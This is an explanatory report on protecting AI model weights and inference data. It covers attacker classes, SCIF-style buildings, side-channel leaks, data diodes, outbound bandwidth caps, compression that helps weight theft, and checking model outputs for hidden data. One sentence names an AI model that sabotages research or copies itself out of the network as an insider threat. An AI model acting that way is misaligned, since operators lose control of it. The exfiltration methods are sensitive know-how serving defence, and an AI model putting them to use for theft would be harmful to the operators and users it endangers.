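# Physical and Operational Security for Long-Term Protection of AI Model Weights and Inference Data

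## What must be protected, from whom and for how long

Security for AI model weights and inference data is a branch of information security that covers the buildings, machines and people that run large AI models, and how outsiders or staff could copy or alter what those models contain. A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, plus a comparatively short program that uses them. During training, computers adjust the numbers over weeks or months until the model does its tasks well. The finished numbers are the model weights. Inference means running a trained model. Inference data is whatever passes through the running model or whatever the operator records from it: prompts, outputs, intermediate memory and logs.

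Weights are expensive to make and cheap to use. RAND, an American research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), whose terminology later work has adopted. A thief avoids the training cost and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Anyone who holds stolen weights can also remove the model's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights.

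Model weights are unusually large for secrets. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download, takes up about 1.56 terabytes even in a compressed format, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Sending that much data takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit line and nearly five months over a one-megabit line. Nobody can memorize such a file or pass it on in conversation, which is why the think tank IAPS called weights "uniquely defensible" in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. But the file fits on a portable drive, so its size does very little to stop someone who can carry a disk out of the door.

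The size of the weights also means that a thief may not be able to use them at once. Tom's Hardware reported that Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more AI chips. A state or a large company already has those, but a lone hacker would have to rent them.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report, deals separately with the methods developers use to build models, because these are found in code, documents and people's heads, and some could leak through an overheard phone call. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method gives the thief nothing to run immediately, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

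Inference data resembles the methods more than the weights in this respect. One prompt may be a few lines long and still contain a patient's diagnosis or a ministry's plans, so limiting how many bytes leave the building does not help much. RAND's 2024 report considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, but later documents include inference data. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a facility that would keep weights, algorithms and inference data confidential and unaltered.

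### Attackers and security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to identify threats to model weights. They compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others are methods spies use, such as bribing an employee, sending a planted candidate to a job interview, tampering with equipment before delivery, or reading the signals that machines emit. The list also includes an armed break-in and a military takeover. For most of the vectors, the researchers found evidence of previous use against real systems.

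They then divided attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and defined a security level for each. The figures below are upper bounds for a single operation by an attacker in each class.

| Class | Comparable to | Time | Budget | Typical actors | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
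| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with few resources but real access | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | SL4 |
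| OC5 | 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | SL5 |

The step from OC4 to OC5 multiplies the budget by a hundred and adds far more dollars than any earlier step. RAND cites a US Department of Defense allocation of at least $3.7 billion for all its cyber operations in 2020, so a billion-dollar operation would be a heavy commitment for any government, even spread over several years. That is why RAND describes OC5 as a handful of operations, whereas the top states can mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year. An OC5 attacker also has access and infrastructure built up over decades, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications, none of which money can buy quickly.

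The levels are cumulative. RAND generally placed each protective measure at the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly carry out the attack in question, then adjusted the result with the experts. The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The goals for SL1 to SL4 describe a system that "can likely thwart" most or all attackers of the matching level, while the goal for SL5 describes a system for which someone could plausibly claim this.

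The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. National security experts told RAND that victims and governments never disclosed the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of, so public evidence cannot settle the disagreement. SL5 is best read as an informed design target that nobody has measured. RAND also assumed a foreign attacker working in secret, and warned that a company whose own government might use state power against it would have a significantly harder time.

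### The SL5 Standard

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected that achieving it would take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first attempt to set out what SL5 would require. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, published in March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. The Task Force's technical group includes about a hundred people from AI companies, government security and data center operators. MATS, a research training program, says the team is now building mock SL5 data centers with AI companies.

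The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to; it does not ask them to run at SL5 today. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. Given the 2028 or 2029 goal, Thiergart and colleagues focused the first version on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips with the right security features and a system for vetting staff. They wrote the requirements as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so the draft lists what SL5 adds or changes and leaves out much else that an operator would need.

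The draft by Thiergart and colleagues has a wider scope than RAND's. It covers weights above a capability threshold that the company sets, research that would help a rival, and the data going in and out of the models, since an attacker could use inputs to plant a hidden flaw and outputs to imitate the model. Thiergart and colleagues want these assets kept secret, intact and available. Their draft puts all the hardware in protected "Red Zones" on a network with no outside connection, and reserves weight enclaves within that network for the machines that touch the weights directly. They also treat an AI model that acts against its operator, by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the network, as an insider threat.

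The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against the most capable states. RAND is more confident in its 2026 proposal, but that proposal covers an easier case, a facility that only runs models that have already been trained. RAND believes operators could build it now from proven technology if they accept fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access.

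### Why the period is years

RAND's definitions of the security levels don't specify a length of time. The feasibility scores behind them apply to a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If, hypothetically, each serious attempt had a 5% chance of working and one came every year, the chance of at least one success over ten years would be about 40%, assuming the attempts are independent. A facility that looks safe for a year may therefore not be safe for a decade. An OC5 operation can also take years, so the attacker may have started long before the defender notices anything.

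Weights and logs also last a long time. Weights stay in the facility for as long as the model is in service. Some models are never made public. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, cite Anthropic's judgment that the cyber capabilities of its Mythos Preview model were too dangerous for public release. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to get a growing share of a leading model's value from using it in their own research, which is another reason to keep models in-house. A retired model remains a target as long as an archived copy exists, and logs can be kept longer than the model that produced them. Encryption does not fully remove the risk, because a thief can store an encrypted copy and wait for the key to leak or the encryption method to be broken.

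### How quickly the secret loses value

There is a good case that all this overstates the problem, because competitors catch up and some give their weights away. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Customers also notice the difference in price. In July 2026 an average test task cost $2.75 on Anthropic's Fable and $0.95 on Kimi K3, a slightly less capable model, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Spending billions to guard a model's weights for ten years may not be worth it if a model nearly as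 good will be free within a year.

A rival can build a competing model without stealing the weights. It can train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation, or it can hire people who know the methods or steal the methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some methods are strategically worth more than any single model, and securing the weights does not protect those methods.

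The catch-up figures are less reliable than they look. In September 2026, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one widely used index. By November, the leading Chinese model was 18 points behind on a revised version of that index, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could stretch the lag to nine months. Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months applies to models running on large hosted systems, and the best open model that fits on a single server was further behind. Benchmarks also cover only models that testers can access, so a model that its developer keeps internal may stay ahead for longer than published figures indicate.

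Even if a lead is short, that settles how long weights need protection only for some harms. The objection seems largely right about a company's commercial edge, because most of what a thief could gain in the market is probably gone within a year or so. It is harder to say how long a national advantage lasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, which would make a few months of secrecy very valuable. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found nobody with a clear answer. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a method may stay valuable for weeks or years.

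To prevent misuse, weights need protection until comparable abilities are available to anyone who wants them. For hacking, that wait is currently short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, put open models six to seven months behind in October 2026. But the wait depends on other developers continuing to release their models. If they withheld models with dangerous abilities in biology, for example, an old model's weights could remain worth guarding until someone released an equivalent.

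An operator has to protect a model against tampering for as long as anyone relies on it, whether or not its weights are still secret. Thiergart argues that sabotage becomes more tempting as rivals become more evenly matched, because damaging a competitor's model at a critical moment could make that competitor permanently lose its lead.

Conversations with a model lose little of their sensitivity over time. A patient's questions about an illness are just as private after a rival releases a better model, and a government's deliberations can stay sensitive for decades. The operator can delete these records early, which it can't do with a model in daily use, but deletion only helps if nobody else has already copied them.

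## The building: barriers, alarms and shielding

Building security should keep people from reaching the disks that hold model weights. Governments have long protected secrets this way in ordinary-looking buildings, and the SL5 draft takes most of its building requirements from a US rule for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The rule, *ICD 705*, is a 2010 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It allows staff to handle a specially restricted class of intelligence only in accredited rooms that meet uniform requirements, called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). SCIFs range from the size of a shipping container to a whole building and cost $350 to $1,000 per square foot on average, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, put the number of secure areas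 of all grades in private American companies at more than ten thousand, so many builders and guards already know the rules.

### From the fence to the rack

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the construction details. An intruder usually meets an outer layer first, such as a fence with a controlled gate, a building with its own access controls, or a ring of alarmed offices. These layers exist mainly to raise the chance that someone notices the intruder before the intruder reaches the room.

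The room's basic wall is three layers of plasterboard on studs, with sound-absorbing fill and a seal at floor and ceiling. It protects better against eavesdropping than against forced entry. Where secret material is left in the open and the room has no outer layer of security, builders add steel mesh or half-inch plywood. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center relies on either of these reinforced walls for five minutes of protection against forced entry at many overseas sites. A vault needs eight inches of reinforced concrete or quarter-inch steel plate. Floors and ceilings have to match the walls, and any air duct with an opening larger than 96 square inches (a square about 25 centimeters on a side) generally needs bars or a grille. The room has one main door, with a combination lock and hinges that nobody can take apart from outside.

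Motion sensors and door switches monitor the room when it is empty. If the alarm system fails, cleared staff must occupy the room or guards must watch its perimeter until the system works again. How fast guards must respond to an alarm depends on how staff store the secrets. In closed storage, staff put everything into approved safes when they leave, and guards have 15 minutes to respond. In open storage, material stays out on desks and shelves, and guards have five minutes, or 15 if the site has outer layers of security.

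Thiergart and colleagues apply this scheme to their Red Zones and tighten it in places. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier. They ban windows unless a safety code requires one, whereas the US specification only discourages them. A SCIF should have an entrance vestibule where practical, chiefly to block the view and muffle sound, but a Red Zone must have interlocking double doors at every entry and exit, with sensors that detect a second person following the first. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff may move around inside without an escort, and they must always do so in pairs. Cables that carry weight enclave traffic out of the zone run through hardened, alarmed conduit so that an attacker can't tap them unnoticed.

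The SL5 draft lists alarm response times of five minutes for open storage and 15 for closed, but leaves out the US specification's exception for sites with outer layers. Because the draft also calls for outer layers, a builder who went back to the US specification could argue for the 15-minute response and the plasterboard wall. Five minutes looks like the right reading, since servers in use are much closer to open storage; nobody can lock a rack in a safe while it is answering users. The company's own security chief or site security manager would settle such questions, whereas a government official would accredit a SCIF. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

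### Whether the guards arrive in time

Whether five minutes is fast enough depends on how much the intruder still has to do. In the 1970s Sandia, a US national laboratory, built this comparison into a model for nuclear sites called EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption). *Users Guide for EASI Graphics* (Sasser, 1978) explains that guards can prevent theft or sabotage only if, when the alarm reaches them, the intruder needs more time to finish than they need to arrive. Delaying the intruder before the first alarm therefore doesn't help. A door that takes ten minutes to cut through gives guards ten minutes if a sensor reacts to the first cut, but none if the only sensor is in the room behind it.

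Suppose an intruder has to pass three independent sensors that detect people with probabilities 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and an alarm from any of them gives the guards enough time to respond. The intruder evades all three with probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.5%, so the guards interrupt 98.5% of attempts. If the guards are slower and only an alarm from the first sensor gives them enough time, they interrupt 50% of attempts, even though the sensors still detect 98.5% of intruders.

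The full model also allows for messages that fail to reach the guards and for variation in the intruder's and guards' timing. For each sensor, EASI multiplies three probabilities: that no earlier sensor has raised the alarm, that this one does, and that the guards then arrive in time. It then adds the products for all the sensors. The probability that the guards arrive in time is approximately 1/(1 + e^(−1.7m/s)), where m is the average of the intruder's remaining time minus the guards' response time, and s is the standard deviation of that difference.

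In Sasser's example, a saboteur gets through a fence and crosses open ground, where a camera has a 30% chance of detecting them. The saboteur then forces an outer door, walks down a hallway and forces an inner door. Each door has an alarm that works 97% of the time but goes off only once the door gives way. Any alarm has a 90% chance of reaching the guards, who take four minutes on average to respond.

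- The camera leaves the guards 7.6 minutes, which is ample, so it contributes 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percentage points.
- The outer door leaves 3.6 minutes, slightly too few. The guards arrive in time only about 13% of the time, which adds 8 points.
- The inner door leaves six seconds and adds nothing.

The total is 35%. If the guards arrive in three minutes, it rises to about 87%, because the outer door's alarm then usually comes early enough. With the original guards, raising the camera's detection rate from 30% to 80% brings the total to only 75%. A barrier that drops in the hallway when the outer door opens and holds the saboteur there for at least two minutes brings the total to about 90%.

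The same formula can be applied to the SCIF numbers. If a wall lasts five minutes and the guards take five minutes on average to arrive, the margin is zero and they arrive in time only half the time. Even that assumes the alarm goes off as soon as the intruder starts on the wall. Motion sensors inside the room react only after the intruder is through, so a server hall probably gains more from good detection at the fence than from a thicker wall.

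A saboteur only has to reach the rack, but a thief also has to take something away. Copying the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 onto a portable drive at one gigabyte per second would take 26 minutes, which gives guards plenty of time to respond. But removing a drive from a server takes seconds, which is one reason to encrypt stored weights.

EASI's results depend on its assumptions. If all three alarms in the simple example share one line that works 90% of the time, the 98.5% drops to about 89%. Sasser also noted that the analyst has to pick the route to analyze, and the model can't identify the one an attacker would choose. The results also depend on the guards being able to at least hold the intruder until help comes, which is doubtful against the armed assault on RAND's list of attacks.

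The inputs also degrade over time. The US specification allows one false alarm every 30 days in each section of an alarm system. A large site with 20 sections could therefore have more than 240 a year and still comply, and guards who have responded to that many may respond more slowly to the next alarm. Only timed drills and mock attacks can show whether guards who once responded in four minutes still do.

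### Signals that leave the building

An attacker may be able to gather information without entering the building. Changing currents in chips and cables give off radio waves. A processor's power draw changes with its workload, and these changes travel back along the supply line. They also make electrical components vibrate and emit a faint, high-pitched sound. The processor's heat output also changes with the workload, but slowly. Cooling pipes carry sound, and cooling water conducts electricity slightly, so a voltage applied at one end may be measurable at the other.

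An eavesdropper can record the signals that equipment gives off by accident. An attacker who has already planted software or hardware inside can also make the machine transmit on purpose, which produces a much stronger signal and gets data out even when the network has no outside connection.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the American AI research institute MIRI, describes several public demonstrations of passive eavesdropping. In 1985 Wim van Eck showed that a receiver outside a building could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen inside. In 2013 researchers stole encryption keys by listening to a processor at work. In 2020 another group used a telescope to recover speech from the flicker of a hanging light bulb. These secrets were all small, and none of the measurements MIRI collected shows anyone recovering a large model's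 weights by passive listening, though intelligence agencies don't publish their best results.

Most of the measured data rates are for deliberate transmission. The table gives some of the rates MIRI gathered from other researchers' experiments and how long it would take to send Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes at each rate.

| Path | Sender | Bits per second | Time for 1.56 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration through 6 cm of steel | Transducers pressed against the metal | 17 million | 8 days |
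| Ultrasound across 6 meters of air | Purpose-built transducer | 180,000 | 2 years |
| Radio through a 15 cm concrete wall | Ordinary memory chips | 100,000 | 4 years |
| Power line | Software that varies the processor's load | 1,000 | 400 years |
| Magnetic field through a metal cage, at 1.5 meters | Software that varies the processor's load | 40 | 10,000 years |

These are laboratory results, and some depended on conditions a thief would struggle to arrange, such as clean, flat metal with gel between it and the transducer. The weights look fairly safe from planted software that uses only standard parts, but much less safe from hidden hardware. Keys and conversations are small enough to send out quickly. A 256-bit encryption key takes about six seconds at the slowest rate in the table, and a page of text takes less than half a minute over the power line. A thief who already has an encrypted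 copy of the weights needs only the key to read them.

### Shielding, filters and retrofits

Under the 2021 specification, a TEMPEST specialist decided case by case whether a SCIF needed radio shielding, partly based on how much the signal would weaken before it left the area the occupants could inspect. ODNI tightened this in 2025. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a law firm's advice to landlords and contractors, describes the change as the largest in 15 years and reports that walls, ceilings and doors must now include shielding and power lines need filters. DAVIS Construction's guide for builders, *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), gives the new minimum as 40 decibels for frequencies from 10 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which reduces a signal to one ten-thousandth of its power.

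Fisher gives the end of 2028 as the deadline for existing US facilities, while Stolley and colleagues say contractors have four to five years, depending on the agency. Many old SCIFs may need a complete rebuild, which can cost less than a retrofit. Accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months. U.S. Congress (2025) enacted a section on estimating the cost of compliance. The SL5 draft cites the older texts, although Thiergart and colleagues accept that SL5 may need an updated version. Their goal of switching to SL5 within six months is realistic only if the shielding is already in the walls.

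The proposed design has two layers of radio shielding. One surrounds the whole Red Zone, and inside it the machines that process the weights stand in shielded racks built to NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency specification. According to MIRI, some existing enclosures of this type weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 100 megahertz to 10 gigahertz, which reduces them to one ten-billionth of their original power. A one-millimeter steel sheet absorbs far more than that at the frequencies of memory chips, so signals leak through the door seal, the air vent and every hole for a cable or pipe rather than through the metal.

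A shielded box still has to let electricity in, and filters on the power lines don't by themselves stop an attacker who has planted hardware from sending data out. A filter passes the 60-hertz supply and blocks faster signals, but commercial filters also let through frequencies of up to several thousand hertz. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum data rate through that gap, in bits per second, as B × log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the width of the frequency band in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. For a gap of 10,000 hertz and a signal as strong as the noise, MIRI calculates 10,000 bits per second for each cable. If the signal is a hundred times stronger than the noise, the result is about 67,000. A group of eight AI racks has 64 such cables. At that higher rate, a hidden transmitter on each could send up to 4.3 million bits per second in total, enough to move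 Kimi K3 in about five weeks.

MIRI's design both weakens the signal S and raises the noise N. It encloses each group of eight racks in sheet metal, with bends in the openings for air and cables. Jammers inside add unpredictable noise, and sensors supplied with the jamming pattern subtract it to detect any other signal. Cooling water falls through open air into a clear plastic tank, which breaks the path for sound, and a ground connection drains off any voltage. Soft mounts stop vibrations from passing into the floor. A sheet of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel. The parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks.

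The estimate comes from three weeks of desk research, assumes mass production and leaves out guards and inspections. Nobody has built a prototype. MIRI also intended the design for an international AI agreement, not for preventing theft. Under such an agreement, inspectors would monitor a data center whose owner might cheat, and the owner would lose if they caught a single violation. A foreign agency caught using a hidden transmitter to steal data loses the transmitter and some secrecy but can try again, and the defender loses if any attempt succeeds.

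MIRI also accepts a leak of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, Kimi K3's weights would take 79 years to leak, so even this imperfect retrofit would protect weights well if it performed as designed. It would do little to protect prompts or encryption keys, and a key would leak in a twentieth of a second. An operator who wants to protect those needs a much tighter shield or has to keep malicious parts out of the servers.

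### From a room to a hall

The SCIF rules are written for rooms that need few openings. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants as few holes in the perimeter as possible, electricity that enters at a single point, and no pipes or cables that merely pass through. An AI data center can draw hundreds of megawatts, and nearly all of that power leaves as heat. Removing 100 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 2.4 tonnes of water every second, and the pipes for that flow are large openings in the perimeter. MIRI notes that an enclosure around AI racks would need complicated fittings for air, power and optical cables to shield as well as the 100-decibel enclosures.

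Both the retrofit and the potential leak grow with the number of machines. If a rack and its cooling draw 125 kilowatts, 100 megawatts supports 800 racks, or 100 of MIRI's groups. The retrofit would then cost $3.5 million to $15 million, which is trivial next to $3.2 billion of hardware, but staff would have to maintain filters on 6,400 power cables for years. If each group leaks 5,000 bits per second and sends a different part of the model, sending the whole model would take less than ten months instead of 79 years. An attacker would need a transmitter in every group. Installing them by hand would be hard, but someone who corrupts a component at the factory could conceivably do it.

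A big hall may offer some protection against passive eavesdropping. Someone who measures the current at the site's main supply sees the combined load of thousands of machines, and probably can't pick out one user's prompt. The size of the hall does not protect against planted software that makes many machines vary their load in step.

Rules written for individual rooms don't easily cover the systems that rooms share. When two protected zones use the same cooling loop or power supply, a signal can pass between them through the pipes or wires, and a single fault or act of sabotage can stop both. Fire protection also conflicts with security, because people must be able to get out quickly and firefighters must be able to get in. SCIF rules partly address this with exits that sound an alarm whenever they open and intrusion alarms that work independently of the fire system. But the rules were not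 written for a hall so large that a guard might spend two of the five minutes allowed for a response running from one end to the other.

Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire systems between zones, whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether shielded racks must meet the full NSA specification. A small enclosure, such as a group of racks with its own shield, filters and break in the cooling water, needs smaller openings than a whole hall, and staff can test it or take it out of service without stopping everything else. However, using small enclosures means maintaining more doors, seals and filters, and opening some of them again for every hardware upgrade.

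## The network boundary: isolation, one-way links and outbound caps

Shielding doesn't stop data from leaving through the cable that carries answers to users, and a fast cable could carry all the weights out within hours. If people outside need the model, an operator can't remove the cable but can control what crosses the boundary, in which direction and how much.

### From prompt to answer

Thiergart and colleagues set out most of the route into a protected facility and back:

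1. The prompt arrives in a staging area, whose machines are physically separate from the internal network.
2. Software there screens it for malicious code and for adversarial content, meaning text, images or other data designed to make an AI model misbehave. Anything the software flags or can't process goes into quarantine, where human reviewers check all of it or a sample.
3. A prompt that passes moves to the internal network, and from there through a controlled interface into the weight enclave.
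4. The model produces its answer inside the enclave. Software there can strip out whatever the user doesn't need, such as the model's intermediate reasoning.
5. The answer leaves the enclave through hardware that limits the number of bits per second.

After the last step, the answer is still on the internal network. That network has no outside connection because the SL5 draft is mainly meant for a company's own research. A facility with outside customers needs one more exit, with the same kind of limit.

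Screening is probably the weakest step. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current methods for detecting adversarial content don't stop sophisticated attackers. They want companies to record which version of the detector checked each item, so that staff can recheck old data when detectors improve. Rechecking helps with training data but comes too late for a prompt the model has already answered, and human review is too slow when someone is waiting for a reply. The operator should therefore assume that some hostile prompts get in, including prompts that carry coded instructions to software an attacker planted earlier.

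### Air gaps and data diodes

A system is air-gapped if no network connects it to the outside world, so data crosses only when someone carries it. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, calls air-gapped AI systems a strategic necessity because of the security and privacy concerns that cloud models raise. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues uses the term more loosely. It describes the weight enclave as air-gapped, although the enclave exchanges prompts and answers with an internal network that can span several cities over encrypted links.

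A data diode is a connection that carries data in only one direction. Typically, the sending side has a light source that shines into an optical fiber, and the receiving side has a light sensor and nothing that could transmit. An attacker who takes over the computers on both sides still can't reverse the link, because it has no parts for a return path. This also means the receiver can't confirm what it has received. Ordinary internet connections depend on such confirmations, so a diode needs special software that sends extra data to let the receiver repair errors.

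A single inward diode would stop weights from leaving over that link, but it would also block the model's answers. A single outward diode suits a machine that only reports its status, since nobody can send it commands over the link, but it does nothing to keep the weights in. A chat service needs one diode in each direction, and RAND's proposed inference data center uses diodes as part of its boundary. With two diodes, an attacker can send instructions in through one and receive stolen data through the other, so the operator loses the guarantee of one-way traffic that a single diode provides. The pair still forces incoming and outgoing data through separate checkpoints, and an attacker who takes over the incoming checkpoint can't use it to send anything out.

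### How low the cap has to be

Because an attacker may already control machines inside the enclave, Thiergart and colleagues want an outbound cap that holds even if nobody notices the theft. They want hardware to enforce it, for example with a line that physically can't transmit faster than the cap, but they haven't yet proposed a number. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth, among more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

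A model with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits. If outbound traffic is capped at 507 kilobits per second, sending out one copy takes six months, so ten years is long enough to send out 20 copies. For one copy to take ten years, the cap has to be about 25 kilobits per second. At 16 bits per token, that allows roughly 1,600 tokens per second for all users together.

A rate limit that looks strict over a few months is too loose for a decade, unless the operator also limits the total or can detect a theft in progress. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposed limiting the total data that leaves the servers. A simple counter could close the link once, for example, data equal to half the size of the weights has gone out. The operator can safely reset the counter when a model with unrelated weights replaces the old one, but not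 when the new model is only a light revision, because a thief can probably combine pieces of both. The operator also has to be willing to let the link close while customers are waiting.

Greenblatt expected such a budget to be workable because a leading model might generate about as many tokens over its life as it has weights. If demand were much higher, the company would do better to spend more on training a better model. Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful layer of defense. A later note was less optimistic because developers had moved toward smaller models. That shift is partly offset because these models produce much of their text as reasoning, which never has to leave the building.

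The thief can also shrink the weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) looked for compression that suits a thief, who can spend a long time unpacking the file. They grouped similar weights, replaced each group with an entry from a short list, and retrained the damaged model after unpacking it. The retraining used roughly 0.01% as much data as the original training. A model with 1.5 billion weights came down to 1.15 bits per weight, about one-seventh of its size at 8 bits, and lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test.

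The table applies that result to the trillion-weight model, using Brown and colleagues' assumption for text that an average user generates ten pages a day, or about 6,700 tokens.

| Outbound cap | Tokens per second | Users served | Time for an 8-bit copy | Time for a compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 507 kbit/s | 32,000 | 410,000 | 6 months | 26 days |
| 25 kbit/s | 1,600 | 20,000 | 10 years | 17 months |
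| 3.6 kbit/s | 230 | 3,000 | 70 years | 10 years |

Nobody has shown that a trillion-weight model compresses as well as the small one did, though it might compress better. Brown and colleagues found that larger models lost less precision at the same compression. They suggest that a model with 70 billion weights may be compressible to 0.1 bits per weight, but they didn't test how well it would still work. At 0.1 bits per weight, a copy of the trillion-weight model would pass through the 25-kilobit cap in about six and a half weeks.

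The table also assumes that the thief can use the entire cap, which would leave nothing for users, and that nobody notices. Brown and colleagues calculate the chance of a successful theft as (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the theft's length in days. If p is 1%, a six-month theft at 507 kilobits per second succeeds 16% of the time. Compression shortens the theft to 26 days and raises the chance of success to 77%. At 25 kilobits per second, the chance is only about 0.5%, even with compression. The 1% is hypothetical, and a slow leak may well be harder to detect on any given day than a fast one.

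A cap on the main link is no use if data can leave another way. IAPS points out that weights can also leave through management networks, which staff use to restart servers and update their firmware remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data center security standards for AI* recommends isolating these networks and giving them the highest level of protection. The amounts that can leave through separate capped links also add up. If four sites each hold the model behind a cap of 25 kilobits per second, a thief who controls all four can take a quarter of the weights from each and finish an 8-bit copy in two and a half years. The operator therefore has to set one total outbound limit for the model and divide it among all the links and sites.

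### Serving more people through a small cap

A large public service needs far more than 1,600 tokens per second. Researchers have used the example of a terabyte of text a day. At that volume, each day's text would be as large as the trillion-weight model and about 3,650 times what the ten-year cap allows.

Compressing answers lets more users share the same outbound cap. The operator can run the same small language model on both sides of the boundary to predict each next token, so that the sender uses few bits for predictable tokens and more for surprising ones. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method shrank real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size, which would raise the number of users under the 25-kilobit cap from 20,000 to about 200,000. Asking the model to rewrite its answers to competition math problems as briefly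 as possible before compressing them reduced them to 3% to 4% of their original size. The method is fragile because both copies of the small model must make exactly the same predictions, and a tiny numerical difference can garble the rest of a message. One copy also sits outside the enclave, so the operator has to use a small model whose theft it could accept.

They also tried sending only ten bits per answer. A small model outside drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the large model inside sends back only the ten replies. Across eight benchmarks, the small model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed but the large model had solved. This result is less impressive because the large model had the correct answers for reference when it replied, and because on most of the benchmarks the small model did about as well when it answered its own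 questions. Nobody has tested the scheme on tasks such as writing or giving advice, where no single answer is correct.

### Checking answers for hidden data

If the operator inspects outgoing traffic, a thief has to hide the weights in answers that look normal. Several next words, or tokens, are often plausible, and a compromised server can encode data in its choice among them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to check that choice. A model picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can recompute which token the server should have sent. A separate, trusted server does this for a random sample of answers. Checking an answer is more efficient than generating it because the trusted server can process all the tokens at once.

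Honest servers sometimes send a different token too. Chips round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that can tip a near-tie between two tokens. A thief can hide data in these differences. For a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues calculated that a thief using only tokens their checker accepts could hide data amounting to less than 0.5% of the information in the output, with a false-positive rate below 1%. At that rate, a thief who could otherwise copy out a one-terabyte model in a day would need over 200 days, or about a month if they could compress it sevenfold.

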